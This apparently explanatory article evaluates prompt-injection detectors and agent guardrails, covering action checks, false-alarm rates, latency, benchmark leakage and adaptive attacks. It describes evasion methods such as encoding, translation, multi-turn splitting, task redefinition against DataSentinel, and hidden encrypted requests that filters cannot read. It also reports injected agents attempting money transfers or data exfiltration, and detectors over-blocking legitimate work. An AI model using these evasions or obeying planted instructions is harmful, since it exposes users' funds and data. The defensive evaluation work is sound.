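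In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The agent calls a weather tool but also tries to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient, and the check blocks the transfer. The second check would flag a weather report that included the user's bank balance. By default, OpenAI's library blocks only the flagged call or result and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user.

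OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless actions, the default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of the misaligned ones. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano caught none. The published example is an easy case, since the user asks for a meeting and the agent also looks up bank accounts. An attacker can instead misuse a tool that the task requires. In the case of the supplier's email, the employee had asked for a reply, and only the reply's contents were wrong.

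A later edition of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* uses a harder test with 1,046 samples from AgentDojo, plus 537 synthetic attacks. Only 97 of the samples are harmless, so each false alarm raises the false positive rate by about one percentage point, and the test can't measure low rates precisely.

Meta's AlignmentCheck also examines the agent's reasoning. It is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guardrails that also includes Prompt Guard 2. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation, an LLM prompted with a few worked examples reads the whole record of the agent's work and looks for departures from the user's stated goal. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes an AI travel agent that reads a blog with a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside site. If Prompt Guard misses the instruction, AlignmentCheck should stop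 the agent when it starts summarizing the chat, before it sends anything.

AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in a private Meta dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI. LlamaFirewall reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but part of that reduction came from Prompt Guard 2. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) called the alignment checks "still experimental" in *LlamaFirewall*, though Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production.

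Neither check needs the model's activations, and OpenAI's library works with local models and any service that uses the same interface. An outside seller could therefore build a similar product if it received the user's request along with each call, which isn't guaranteed. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes attaching a guardrail to the function that runs an agent's tools on Amazon's platform. This function receives the current call and its arguments but not the user's request or earlier results, so a guardrail there could look for a card number but couldn't judge whether the call served the request. AlignmentCheck also needs the agent's reasoning, which some model providers release only as a summary or not at all.

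The seller also needs a capable judge, which costs money on every call. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, tested two small open judges on 13,054 tool calls, some of them faulty. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.5. When one judge was run three times on the same calls, agreement between its verdicts was about 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges had to decide whether each call was correct, not whether an injection had caused it, and neither was designed for tool calls. Still, a seller couldn't cut costs simply by switching to a small general-purpose judge.

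A provider that also makes the agent already has the whole record. Anthropic runs both kinds of check in the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent. A detector on its servers scans tool results and adds a warning when one looks like an injection, and a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluates each action before it executes. An outside company would need the customer's help to build something similar.

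### Two requests to the email assistant

Suppose an employee in sales tells the assistant, "Summarize today's mail." One message, written like a note from a colleague, contains a request to send the latest contract to an outside address. The assistant reads the mail, which the action check allows, and then proposes emailing the contract to that address. Summarizing mail doesn't require sending anything, so the judge should easily block the call, however natural the message sounds. Per-task permissions like Progent's could also block it.

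The next day, the employee says, "Do what the client's email asks." In the email, the client asks for copies of its last three invoices to be sent to its new accountant. The assistant proposes sending them to an address the company has never used. The employee authorized whatever the email asked for, so the judge should allow the call.

If a thief has broken into the client's account and written the same email with their own address as the accountant's, the judge receives the same request and a nearly identical call. It has no independent statement of what the employee wanted, because she left that to the email. Here is how each method would probably respond, judging by how it works:

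| Method | "Summarize today's mail", with a planted request | "Do what the client's email asks", real client | "Do what the client's email asks", thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| PIShield | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| MELON | Flag if the assistant tries to send | Flag | Flag |
| Action check | Flag if the assistant tries to send | Allow | Allow |

None of these detectors distinguishes the real client from the thief. DataSentinel, PIShield and MELON would block both requests, because each email contains an instruction that the assistant acts on. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) addresses this kind of error, in which legitimate work is mistaken for an attack because there is evidence that a text influenced a tool call. An action check would keep the assistant useful but let the thief's request through.

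More context helps only a little. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the judge the name of the tool that supplied each argument and an excerpt from that tool's output. The judge could then see that the accountant's address came from the client's email, but that is true whether the client or the thief wrote it. Its instructions also define an injection as text addressed to the AI agent, while the thief's email is addressed to the employee. The judge would have a better chance of catching the thief if the email asked for another client's invoices, since the real client would have no reason to want them.

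Delegating more to the agent also makes attacks more likely to succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own injections, sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they left for the agent to decide. In the banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defense succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user delegated the most, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the other sets of tasks generally showed the same pattern.

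For the invoices, the useful evidence is outside the email and the model. The company could check the new address against its customer records, or the employee could phone the client on a number she already has.

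## Error rates, false alarms and delay

A detector in front of the email assistant will sometimes miss an attack and sometimes block an ordinary email, and it delays every email it checks. Vendors usually summarize this in one or two numbers, which can badly mislead buyers because real attacks are rare and the test data may look nothing like the buyer's own mail.

### Scores and thresholds

Moving a detector's threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms without making the detector any better at telling attacks from ordinary mail. As an invented example, suppose a detector scores four attacks at 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and four harmless emails at 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05.

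| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 attacks | 2 of 4 harmless emails | 4 of 6 flags |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Precision, the share of flags that are right, matters most to whoever has to deal with them.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting as half. In the example, the attack scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

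AUROC lets researchers compare detectors without agreeing on a threshold, but it also counts performance at thresholds no company would use. For example, a threshold that flagged a third of ordinary mail would be unacceptable however many attacks it caught.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless requests, so its precision is 950 / 10,940, or about 8.7%. An analyst who spent one minute on each flag would need about 182 hours to review them all, and the detector would still have missed 50 attacks.

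In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and π the share of requests that are attacks,

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves 999 false alarms and raises precision to about 49%. Raising the detection rate to 100% while the false positive rate stays at 1% would raise precision only to 9.1%. When attacks are this rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate.

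Precision also depends on π, the share of requests that are attacks, which most companies can only guess. If one request in 100 were an attack, the original detector's precision would be about 49%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, which is common in research, it would be 99%. A vendor could truthfully report 99% precision even though nine in ten flags would be wrong for a customer who receives far fewer attacks.

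### Harmless text that looks like an attack

False alarms are more likely on harmless mail that contains words common in attacks. A detector that has learned to associate "ignore" and "previous" with attacks may flag a supplier's email that says, "Please ignore my previous email, the delivery is on the 15th." Researchers call this over-defense. Hao Li, Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues built a test for it called NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words common in injections.

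In September, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, reported how often eight guard models flagged these prompts:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
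| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

Each column covers 113 prompts, so 0.9% is a single false alarm. Granite Guardian's false alarms rose from two to twelve, the only large increase. A higher threshold wouldn't always help, since WildGuard's one false alarm on the prompts with two trigger words had a confidence score of 99%.

Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and tests how well it can fill them in, rather than predicting a label directly. It does this first assuming that the text is unsafe and then that it is safe, and flags the text if log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe) is above zero. This is meant to make every word contribute to the verdict. When the researchers showed other guards a prompt a tenth at a time, the estimated probability that it was unsafe often jumped from low to nearly 1 at a single alarming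 phrase.

The table favors these guards because they are trained to detect harmful content, not phrases such as "ignore previous". On harmless prompts with alarming content, such as how to kill a mosquito, WildGuard flagged 23% and the smaller Granite Guardian 72%. NotInject also contains no attacks, so a guard can get a perfect score by flagging nothing. This may have helped ShieldGemma, since two of its three sizes had average F1 scores of only about 0.36 on tests that included harmful texts.

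### A different winner for each kind of data

A detector built for prompt injection did much worse on NotInject. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, May 2026) tested the scanner from LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit that uses Protect AI's DeBERTa detector, on the 339 harmless NotInject prompts mixed with 339 real injections. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts, the scanner caught one attack (0.3%). With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught none. Protect AI's own test had shown almost perfect detection.

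On a larger and more conventional set of injections, however, the scanner caught more attacks at both thresholds than the best detector Akinrele and Gowda had trained themselves. They had trained their detectors on 694 prompts and compared them on four kinds of test data using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless texts.

| Test data | Detector with the highest macro-F1 | Its detection rate at 5% false positives | LLM Guard's detection rate at 5% false positives |
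|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | RoBERTa encoder (0.95) | 96% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa encoder (0.75) | 52% | 21% |
| Injections and NotInject prompts | Word counts (0.81) | 54% | 0.3% |
| Conventional injection benchmark | Embeddings plus rules (0.73) | 24% | 33% |

A different detector performed best in each test. The word-count model, the simplest of them, beat both encoders on the NotInject mixture. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to telltale words in that set's attacks, so the model's lead probably wouldn't hold against attacks with different wording.

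The drop after the first row is more worrying. A buyer who tested only on data like the training data would expect to catch 96% of attacks. At the stricter limit of 1% false positives, every detector missed more than half of the attacks in each of the other three sets. Training on more than 694 prompts would probably help. The results also varied between training runs. On the NotInject mixture, the DeBERTa encoder caught an average of 60% of attacks at 5% false positives, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points over three runs that differed only in which prompts they drew from the same pool.

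Results also depend on which part of the conversation a guard reads. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 18 guards detect harmful content. PolyGuard was best on users' prompts, but YuFeng-XGuard was best on the model's reasoning and final answers. WildGuard's F1 score fell from 0.86 on prompts to 0.60 on reasoning.

### The same detectors at two thresholds

The ranking of detectors can change with the threshold, even on a single test set. In November, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compared detectors on 150 harmless queries, half of which contained trigger words such as "password", and 150 attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack each other's LLM defenses.

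Seven of the detectors were decision models, a new kind of language model that writes no text and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Delaunay compared them with two ordinary LLMs, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-8B. In one mode, these answered with a single token, and the probabilities of the possible tokens served as the score. In another, they reasoned step by step first. These are some of the results:

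| Detector | Median delay | Detection rate at a threshold of 0.5 | Detection rate at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.044 s | 10.7% | 22.7% | 0.909 |
| d1-3B | 0.023 s | 56.7% | 81.3% | 0.978 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.341 s | 73.3% | 79.3% | 0.990 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.060 s | 82.0% | 98.7% | 0.997 |
| Clef-27B | 0.823 s | 96.0% | 98.7% | 0.998 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, single token | 0.111 s | 52.0% | 94.7% | 0.984 |
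| Gemma4-8B, single token | 0.079 s | 67.3% | 97.3% | 0.996 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 28.6 s | 55.3% | 55.3% | 0.984 |
| Gemma4-8B, reasoning | 51.9 s | 83.3% | 87.3% | 0.973 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, Clef-Flash-9B looks clearly better than Gemma4-8B answering with a single token. When each model's threshold is set to allow 1% false positives, they perform about equally. Gemma ranks attacks above harmless queries nearly as well as Clef does, but it scores many attacks below 0.5. In this comparison, a company that buys a decision model mostly gets a sensible default, which has some value if it won't tune anything.

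AUROC would have been a poor guide to these results. Nimble-9B has a higher AUROC than single-token Qwen, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 79.3% of the attacks, while Qwen caught 94.7%.

These results come from a test with only 150 harmless queries. One percent of that is one or two queries, so a couple of borderline examples determine each threshold in the 1% column. Every detector in the table except Tev1-0.8B had no false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, but Delaunay reports that the 95% confidence interval for zero out of 150 runs up to 2.4%. At that rate, the service with a million requests would have about 24,000 false alarms. To show with the same confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,700 harmless queries with no false alarms. The test also used fixed attacks, and detectors do much worse against attackers who adapt.

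Qwen's reasoning mode did badly because the software treated unfinished answers as "harmless". Delaunay allowed it 2,048 tokens per query, and it ran out on 59 of the attacks and four of the harmless queries, so the guardrail let those 59 attacks through. Of the answers it finished, 96.6% were correct. Treating every unfinished answer as an attack would have raised the detection rate from 55.3% to 94.7% and added four false alarms. It would still have taken almost half a minute per query.

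### Delay

Security teams can tolerate a long delay if a person has to approve the result anyway. In October, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails on an assistant that reads security alerts and recommends responses for a person to approve, such as blocking an internet address (*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, 2026). Attackers can write part of what the assistant reads, because their requests end up in the logs.

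The researchers inserted 200 attacks, mostly from published jailbreak collections, into realistic log entries and added 1,000 harmless log lines. They ran a 14-billion-parameter model on a single Apple computer. When asked whether each entry was an attack, the model alone caught 25.0% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. With NeMo Guardrails in front of it, the system caught 94.5% and raised one false alarm. The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, and one request in twenty took more than 27 seconds.

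A harmless request needs three LLM calls in a row, one to check the input, one to answer and one to check the answer. An attack that fails the input check needs only one call and is refused in about half a second. Honest users, who send nearly all of the traffic, therefore wait the longest. Because the input check is so fast, most of the 14 seconds must come from writing the answer or checking it. The 0.31-second baseline was only a yes-or-no verdict, which makes the guardrail's share of the delay look larger than it probably is.

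Koutidis and colleagues then tried to speed it up with a cascade, using a 3-billion-parameter model as the first check. This cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but the small model missed so many attacks that the detection rate fell to 58.0%. Sending its "harmless" verdicts to the full system for confirmation restored the detection rate to 95.0%, but raised the average number of LLM calls per request to 3.64, compared with 3.00 without the small model.

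A filter made of ordinary code, with no LLM calls, looked for disguises such as encoded text and lookalike letters. It raised detection slightly, from 94.5% to 95.0%, and barely changed the delay, since most requests are harmless and contain nothing for it to find. The researchers had designed it to undo the same four disguises they used in the test, so its perfect score on the 50 disguised attacks is weak evidence of how well it would work on others.

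Small classifiers are far faster. The guard made by Oblakov and colleagues had a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds, about a thousandth of the delay in the NeMo test. For an agent that takes twenty steps, this guard would add about 0.3 seconds in total, compared with nearly five minutes at 14 seconds per step.

The thousandfold difference is only a rough guide, because the two tests used different computers and the NeMo figure includes the time to write an answer. Delay can also vary widely for the same model, depending on how it is run. Oblakov and colleagues' guard took 14.3 milliseconds, but 32.75 when they changed the settings of the software that ran it. Gemma's reasoning mode took 51.9 seconds in Delaunay's standard setup, which kept part of the model in the computer's main memory, and 9.3 seconds with the whole model on the graphics card. Larger models aren't always slower. In Oblakov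 and colleagues' comparison, a guard with 1 billion parameters took 20.5 milliseconds and one with 0.6 billion took 37.2. They measured one request at a time, so delays from all of these guards could be longer in a busy service.

### Why products are hard to compare

Instead of relying on vendors' numbers, a buyer could look for a test that ran all the candidates on the same data. Oblakov and colleagues ran such a test on 35 openly released guards, using 19 groups of benchmarks. Their own guard came third, but three of the groups were internal test sets that they had also used during development. On the 16 public groups, it came fifth. They released the model but not the training data, the internal test sets or the evaluation code, so nobody else can rerun the whole comparison.

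On a test set held back until the model was final, the guard flagged 56.3% of harmless replies, compared with 4.3% in one of the development sets. The held-back set was unusually hard, with only 71 harmless replies, most of them to role-play jailbreaks. But a buyer who had seen only the 4.3% figure would not have known that the false alarm rate could be so much higher.

Test examples can also leak into training data, which lets a detector score well by memorizing them. Oblakov and colleagues reported that their guard caught 99.9% of the attacks in a Russian injection test, but that at least 27.1% of the test overlapped with its training data. On an English version of the same attacks, it caught 88%. The measured overlap there was low, but the check compared texts only within one language, so it couldn't find Russian training examples that matched English test items. They also flagged a rival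 guard from NVIDIA that had one of the best scores on a public benchmark, because its training data came partly from that benchmark. Many vendors publish a single accuracy figure without an overlap check, so buyers can't tell whether those products have the same problem.

The best evidence would come from real traffic, but the companies that run guardrails often can't read it. *CorrectGuard*, by Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman of Microsoft (2026), explains that major AI platforms let customers choose settings under which the platform keeps no data or restricts human review. The operator can then count how many requests its guardrail blocked but can't check whether those blocks were correct.

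Faulkner and colleagues studied three guards, which were right 58%, 68% and 69% of the time on average and missed about half of the attacks or more. They had another model, GPT-5.4, judge whether each guard's decisions were right. They gave it ten labeled examples from public datasets and tested it on a dataset it had no examples from, repeating this for 13 datasets. In its best versions, GPT-5.4 judged the guards' decisions correctly 84%, 79% and 83% of the time.

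That is a useful improvement, but a slightly odd way to audit a guardrail. The guard gives only two verdicts, so a model that detects a wrong verdict also identifies the right one. The auditor is in effect a second, better guardrail, which the operator could use directly if it had the resources. The auditor also makes mistakes, and these varied a lot between datasets.

Some privacy rules forbid even software from reading the text after the guardrail has run. Faulkner and colleagues therefore tested a small classifier that received only a scrambled fingerprint of each text. Its accuracy was 0.9 percentage points higher than assuming the guard was always right for one guard, 3.1 points higher for another and 0.5 points lower for the third. An operator under such rules would learn almost nothing from it. But customers can usually read their own mail, so a trial on a few thousand of their own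 messages may provide better evidence than the vendor can collect.

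## How detectors are evaded, and what that shows

A trial on a company's own mail gives a good estimate of false alarms but is a weaker test of security, because whoever wrote the attacks had not yet faced this particular detector. A real attacker who gets blocked can reword the message and try again. Most detectors that researchers have tested this way have failed, although the researchers had advantages that a stranger sending emails would lack.

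### Ways past a detector

An attacker can encode a request, misspell it or rewrite it in an odd style, so that the model still understands it but the detector doesn't recognize it. Red Hat lists legal language, poems and invisible characters among the disguises that have worked.

Disguised injections seem to be rare on the open web. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 38,675 attacked web pages, 32,187 of them with injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites. Only 17 pages used encoding. But the researchers found candidate pages with a classifier and 25 search patterns, so the count would miss any disguise that evaded both.

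Detectors are also weaker in languages that their training covered less. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, compared detectors on English prompts and on human-checked translations into seven Southeast Asian languages. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds and is 100 for a perfect detector. These are some of the results:

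| Detector | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 |
| Lakera Guard | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| PolyGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.2 | 85.2 |

Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores. The specialist vendor Lakera lost about as much as OpenAI. The first four services can look worse than the open models partly because some of those services return only coarse ratings, such as low, medium and high. On requests for content that breaks local taboos, Model Armor scored 40.1 even in English, so translation alone wouldn't fix the problem. These results come from a fixed list of harmful content and don't show how much switching languages would help someone planting instructions in an email.

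Guards don't always perform best in English. When Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards, 17 scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. But the two sets contained different prompts, and the Chinese ones may have been easier.

A detector can also miss an attack because it reads only part of the material, or a different version from the one the agent reads. A browser agent may work from a page's HTML, a plainer text version called Markdown, the outline that screen readers use, or a screenshot. Chen and colleagues checked that each injection appeared in all four, but detectors' results still varied between versions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b caught 73.7% of attacks in its best text version, and 87.7% when a flag on any of the three text versions counted as a detection, though that rule would also add false alarms. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 0.78 on its best text version to 0.38 on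 screenshots.

Spreading a request over several messages works against detectors that check one message at a time, because each part may be harmless. The detector can instead read the whole conversation at every turn, but this takes more computation as the conversation grows. In a conversation of 20 messages with 200 tokens each, checking every message once means reading 4,000 tokens. Rereading everything so far at each turn means reading 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000 tokens, unless the detector can store and reuse its earlier work.

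Instructions that look routine are the hardest to catch. Nasr and colleagues found that many attacks that had got past detectors neither looked harmful nor clearly tried to override the user. They concluded that detectors couldn't flag such text without also flagging much more harmless text. Chen and colleagues similarly found that, on the Markdown versions of pages, detection rates dropped by 4.2 percentage points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, but by 13.7 to 15.9 points for three other kinds of attack, including planted preferences and misleading claims about the agent's tools.

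### Small detectors and large models

Some of these failures happen because the detector is worse at interpreting text than the model it protects. The two PolyGuard models score almost the same in English, but in the Southeast Asian languages the smaller one loses 15.5 points and the larger one 7.0. A large general model can usually handle more languages, codes and styles than a small detector, so an attacker can look for text that only the general model can interpret.

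Red Hat explains that a filter has to be fast, which makes it less capable, and that a filter as powerful as the model it protects slows down every prompt and uses more tokens. In tests by Chen and colleagues, checking 1,000 pages cost between $18.95 and $180.61 with the leading models, and about $0.18 with BrowseSafe-Guard, the researchers' own 0.8-billion-parameter text detector.

But that cheap detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, was also the most accurate. On HTML pages it had an F1 score of 0.98 and flagged 1.35% of harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 16 models compared with it, scored 0.92 and flagged 14.3%. BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages. A small detector can evidently beat a far larger model on attacks like those in its training data, so size matters most against new kinds of attack.

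### Twelve defenses against adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published what is still the most thorough test of detectors against an attacker who tries new methods. They attacked 12 defenses: three that add instructions to the prompt, three that train the model to resist, four detectors, and two that rely on a secret (DataSentinel and MELON). The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

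The automated attacks worked by repeatedly rewriting the best attempts, as in the study by Deep and colleagues. In the attacks on detectors, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to 800 attempts per scenario and received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each one. The results below are for an agent that also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a template included in the benchmark.

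| Guardrail | Scenarios in which the fixed attack succeeded | Scenarios in which the adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Google Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

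(The median leaves out scenarios in which no attempt succeeded, and the Protect AI row leaves out some attacks that couldn't work with that detector.)

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. PIGuard's developers had designed it to avoid false alarms and also created NotInject, the test for them. Prompt Guard let the agent work almost normally but stopped almost no attacks.

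With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a guardrail, so a buyer who ran that test would have learned nothing about the guardrails. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no guardrail, 75% with Prompt Guard and 49% with PIGuard.

The researchers trained an attacking model against DataSentinel to switch an application from one task to another, such as from judging a text's sentiment to detecting spam. The application then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense, and DataSentinel missed the attack every time. The attack redefined the original task instead of openly replacing it, and such a redefinition is hard to distinguish from a legitimate clarification.

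MELON relies on an injection having the same effect when the user's request is missing. On Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON works. With that information, it soon found injections that took effect only when the request was present, and its success rate rose to 95%.

People did better than the program. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the program also attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

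Nasr and colleagues tested whether these defenses could be broken at all, so they didn't limit the attacker to realistic resources. They assumed plenty of computing power and, in the strongest tests, full knowledge of the defense, which are both normal assumptions in security research. The contestants had less information, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. A stranger who emails the purchasing department gets no confidence score and may learn only whether a reply arrives. But he can download Prompt Guard or Protect AI's detector and practice on his own computer, where nobody will notice his failed attempts.

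The study also left out CaMeL and similar designs. In most of the study's scenarios, the agent's plan under such a design wouldn't depend on the untrusted text, so the attack would fail.

### Adapting attacks from real websites

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer agents and a smaller budget. Their program starts with an injection from the BrowseSafe++ collection and rewrites it for up to 64 attempts based on how the agent responded. Across seven agents and 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the rewritten ones in 30.66% to 95.41%.

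The researchers then put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one of the agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked and continued its task.

| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the original injection succeeded | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Tasks in which an attack succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
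| Tasks in which an attack succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average attempts needed, counting failures as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed with no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but it prevented a successful attack in only about 3 tasks in 100 because those injections rarely worked on this agent anyway. The detector made more difference once the attacker began to adapt, though this benefit shrank with more attempts. The gap between the two columns is 18.5 percentage points after eight attempts and 9.4 points after 64.

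The detector was more useful against attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, cutting their success rate from 82.1% to 66.7%. Attacks that only had to distort the agent's answer still succeeded 91.3% of the time.

### The proof that some filters must fail

These experiments do not show whether a better filter could work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models no fast filter can work.

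Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but takes a known amount of work to solve. Take a number n that is the product of two large primes, p and q, and a random starting number r. The solver has to square r, keep the remainder after dividing by n, and repeat this t times, which gives

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. Whoever set the puzzle knows p and q, the factors of n, and can skip the repeated squaring by computing e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), then r^e mod n. For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Ten squarings mod 77 produce 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The shortcut gives e = 1,024 mod 60 = 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. In a real puzzle, n is too large for anyone to factor, and t is large enough to make the solver wait.

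In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key. Good encryption looks random, so the attacker can use the encrypted request in place of the random choices that go into writing an ordinary prompt. The result looks like an innocent prompt, but the model in the proof recovers those choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that can't perform the t squarings needed to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so it has to let both through or block both.

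This depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must be as hard as cryptographers believe. The filter must run much faster than the model and have no access to the model's internals. There must also be too many possible innocent prompts for the filter to keep a list of them. The model must unlock and obey hidden requests. Ball and colleagues built such a model for the proof and acknowledge that its behavior may be contrived.

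Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as covering any filter-based system, and quotes Gluch as saying that it rules out aligning models from outside without understanding how they work. The theorem proves only that unfilterable models exist, not that ChatGPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues reply that flaws that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, such as the 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that took over $60 million. This view also has some practical support. Quanta reports that other researchers, inspired by the proof, got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by hiding requests in a form that the models could decode but their filters couldn't.

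The theorem also doesn't give a failure rate. It would still hold if a filter caught nearly every attack that people send. It doesn't cover a detector as powerful as the model, or one that reads the model's activations, as PIShield and Anthropic's probes do. Ball and colleagues doubt that a filter as powerful as the model would make sense, because someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

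A second theorem covers filters on the model's output, even those with more computing power than the model. It applies only when nobody can recognize the harm just by reading the text, as with a complicated business plan that has damaging consequences. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the filter in the study by Deep and colleagues, which searched for exact passwords.

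NIST, the US standards agency, describes another proof, by the researcher Vassilev. It follows the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no finite set of statements can produce a theory that is both complete and free of contradictions. Vassilev argues that any finite set of guardrails likewise leaves some prompt that defeats it. Neither proof shows how long an attacker would take to find that prompt, which is the important question for a company choosing a product.

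### Schulhoff's case against guardrails

Schulhoff, who helped to run the 2025 attacks, concludes that guardrails don't work. He gives several reasons, and some are much better than others.

Schulhoff begins with how vendors sell guardrails. He argues that because every leading LLM can be broken, a vendor's automated attack tool will always find alarming failures, which the vendor then offers a guardrail to fix. He admits that his account of a typical sale is somewhat speculative. It is still a fair warning about sales demonstrations, since any customer's model would have produced equally alarming results, but it doesn't show whether the guardrail works.

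His next argument, based on the number of possible prompts, is weak. He says the number for a model like GPT-5 is a one followed by a million zeros, so a guardrail that catches 99% of attacks would still miss more than anyone could ever test. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and attackers don't pick them at random. The number of attempts an attacker needs is far more informative. In the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median with a guardrail was between 20 and 46 attempts, which supports his conclusion better than his arithmetic does.

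His best argument is his criticism of vendors' tests. Vendors usually test a guardrail on a fixed list of prompts written to attack other models, which makes it look better than it is. The table of adaptive attacks shows how large the difference can be. People in the industry also told him that vendors rely heavily on results in English, which is a concern given the scores in Southeast Asian languages.

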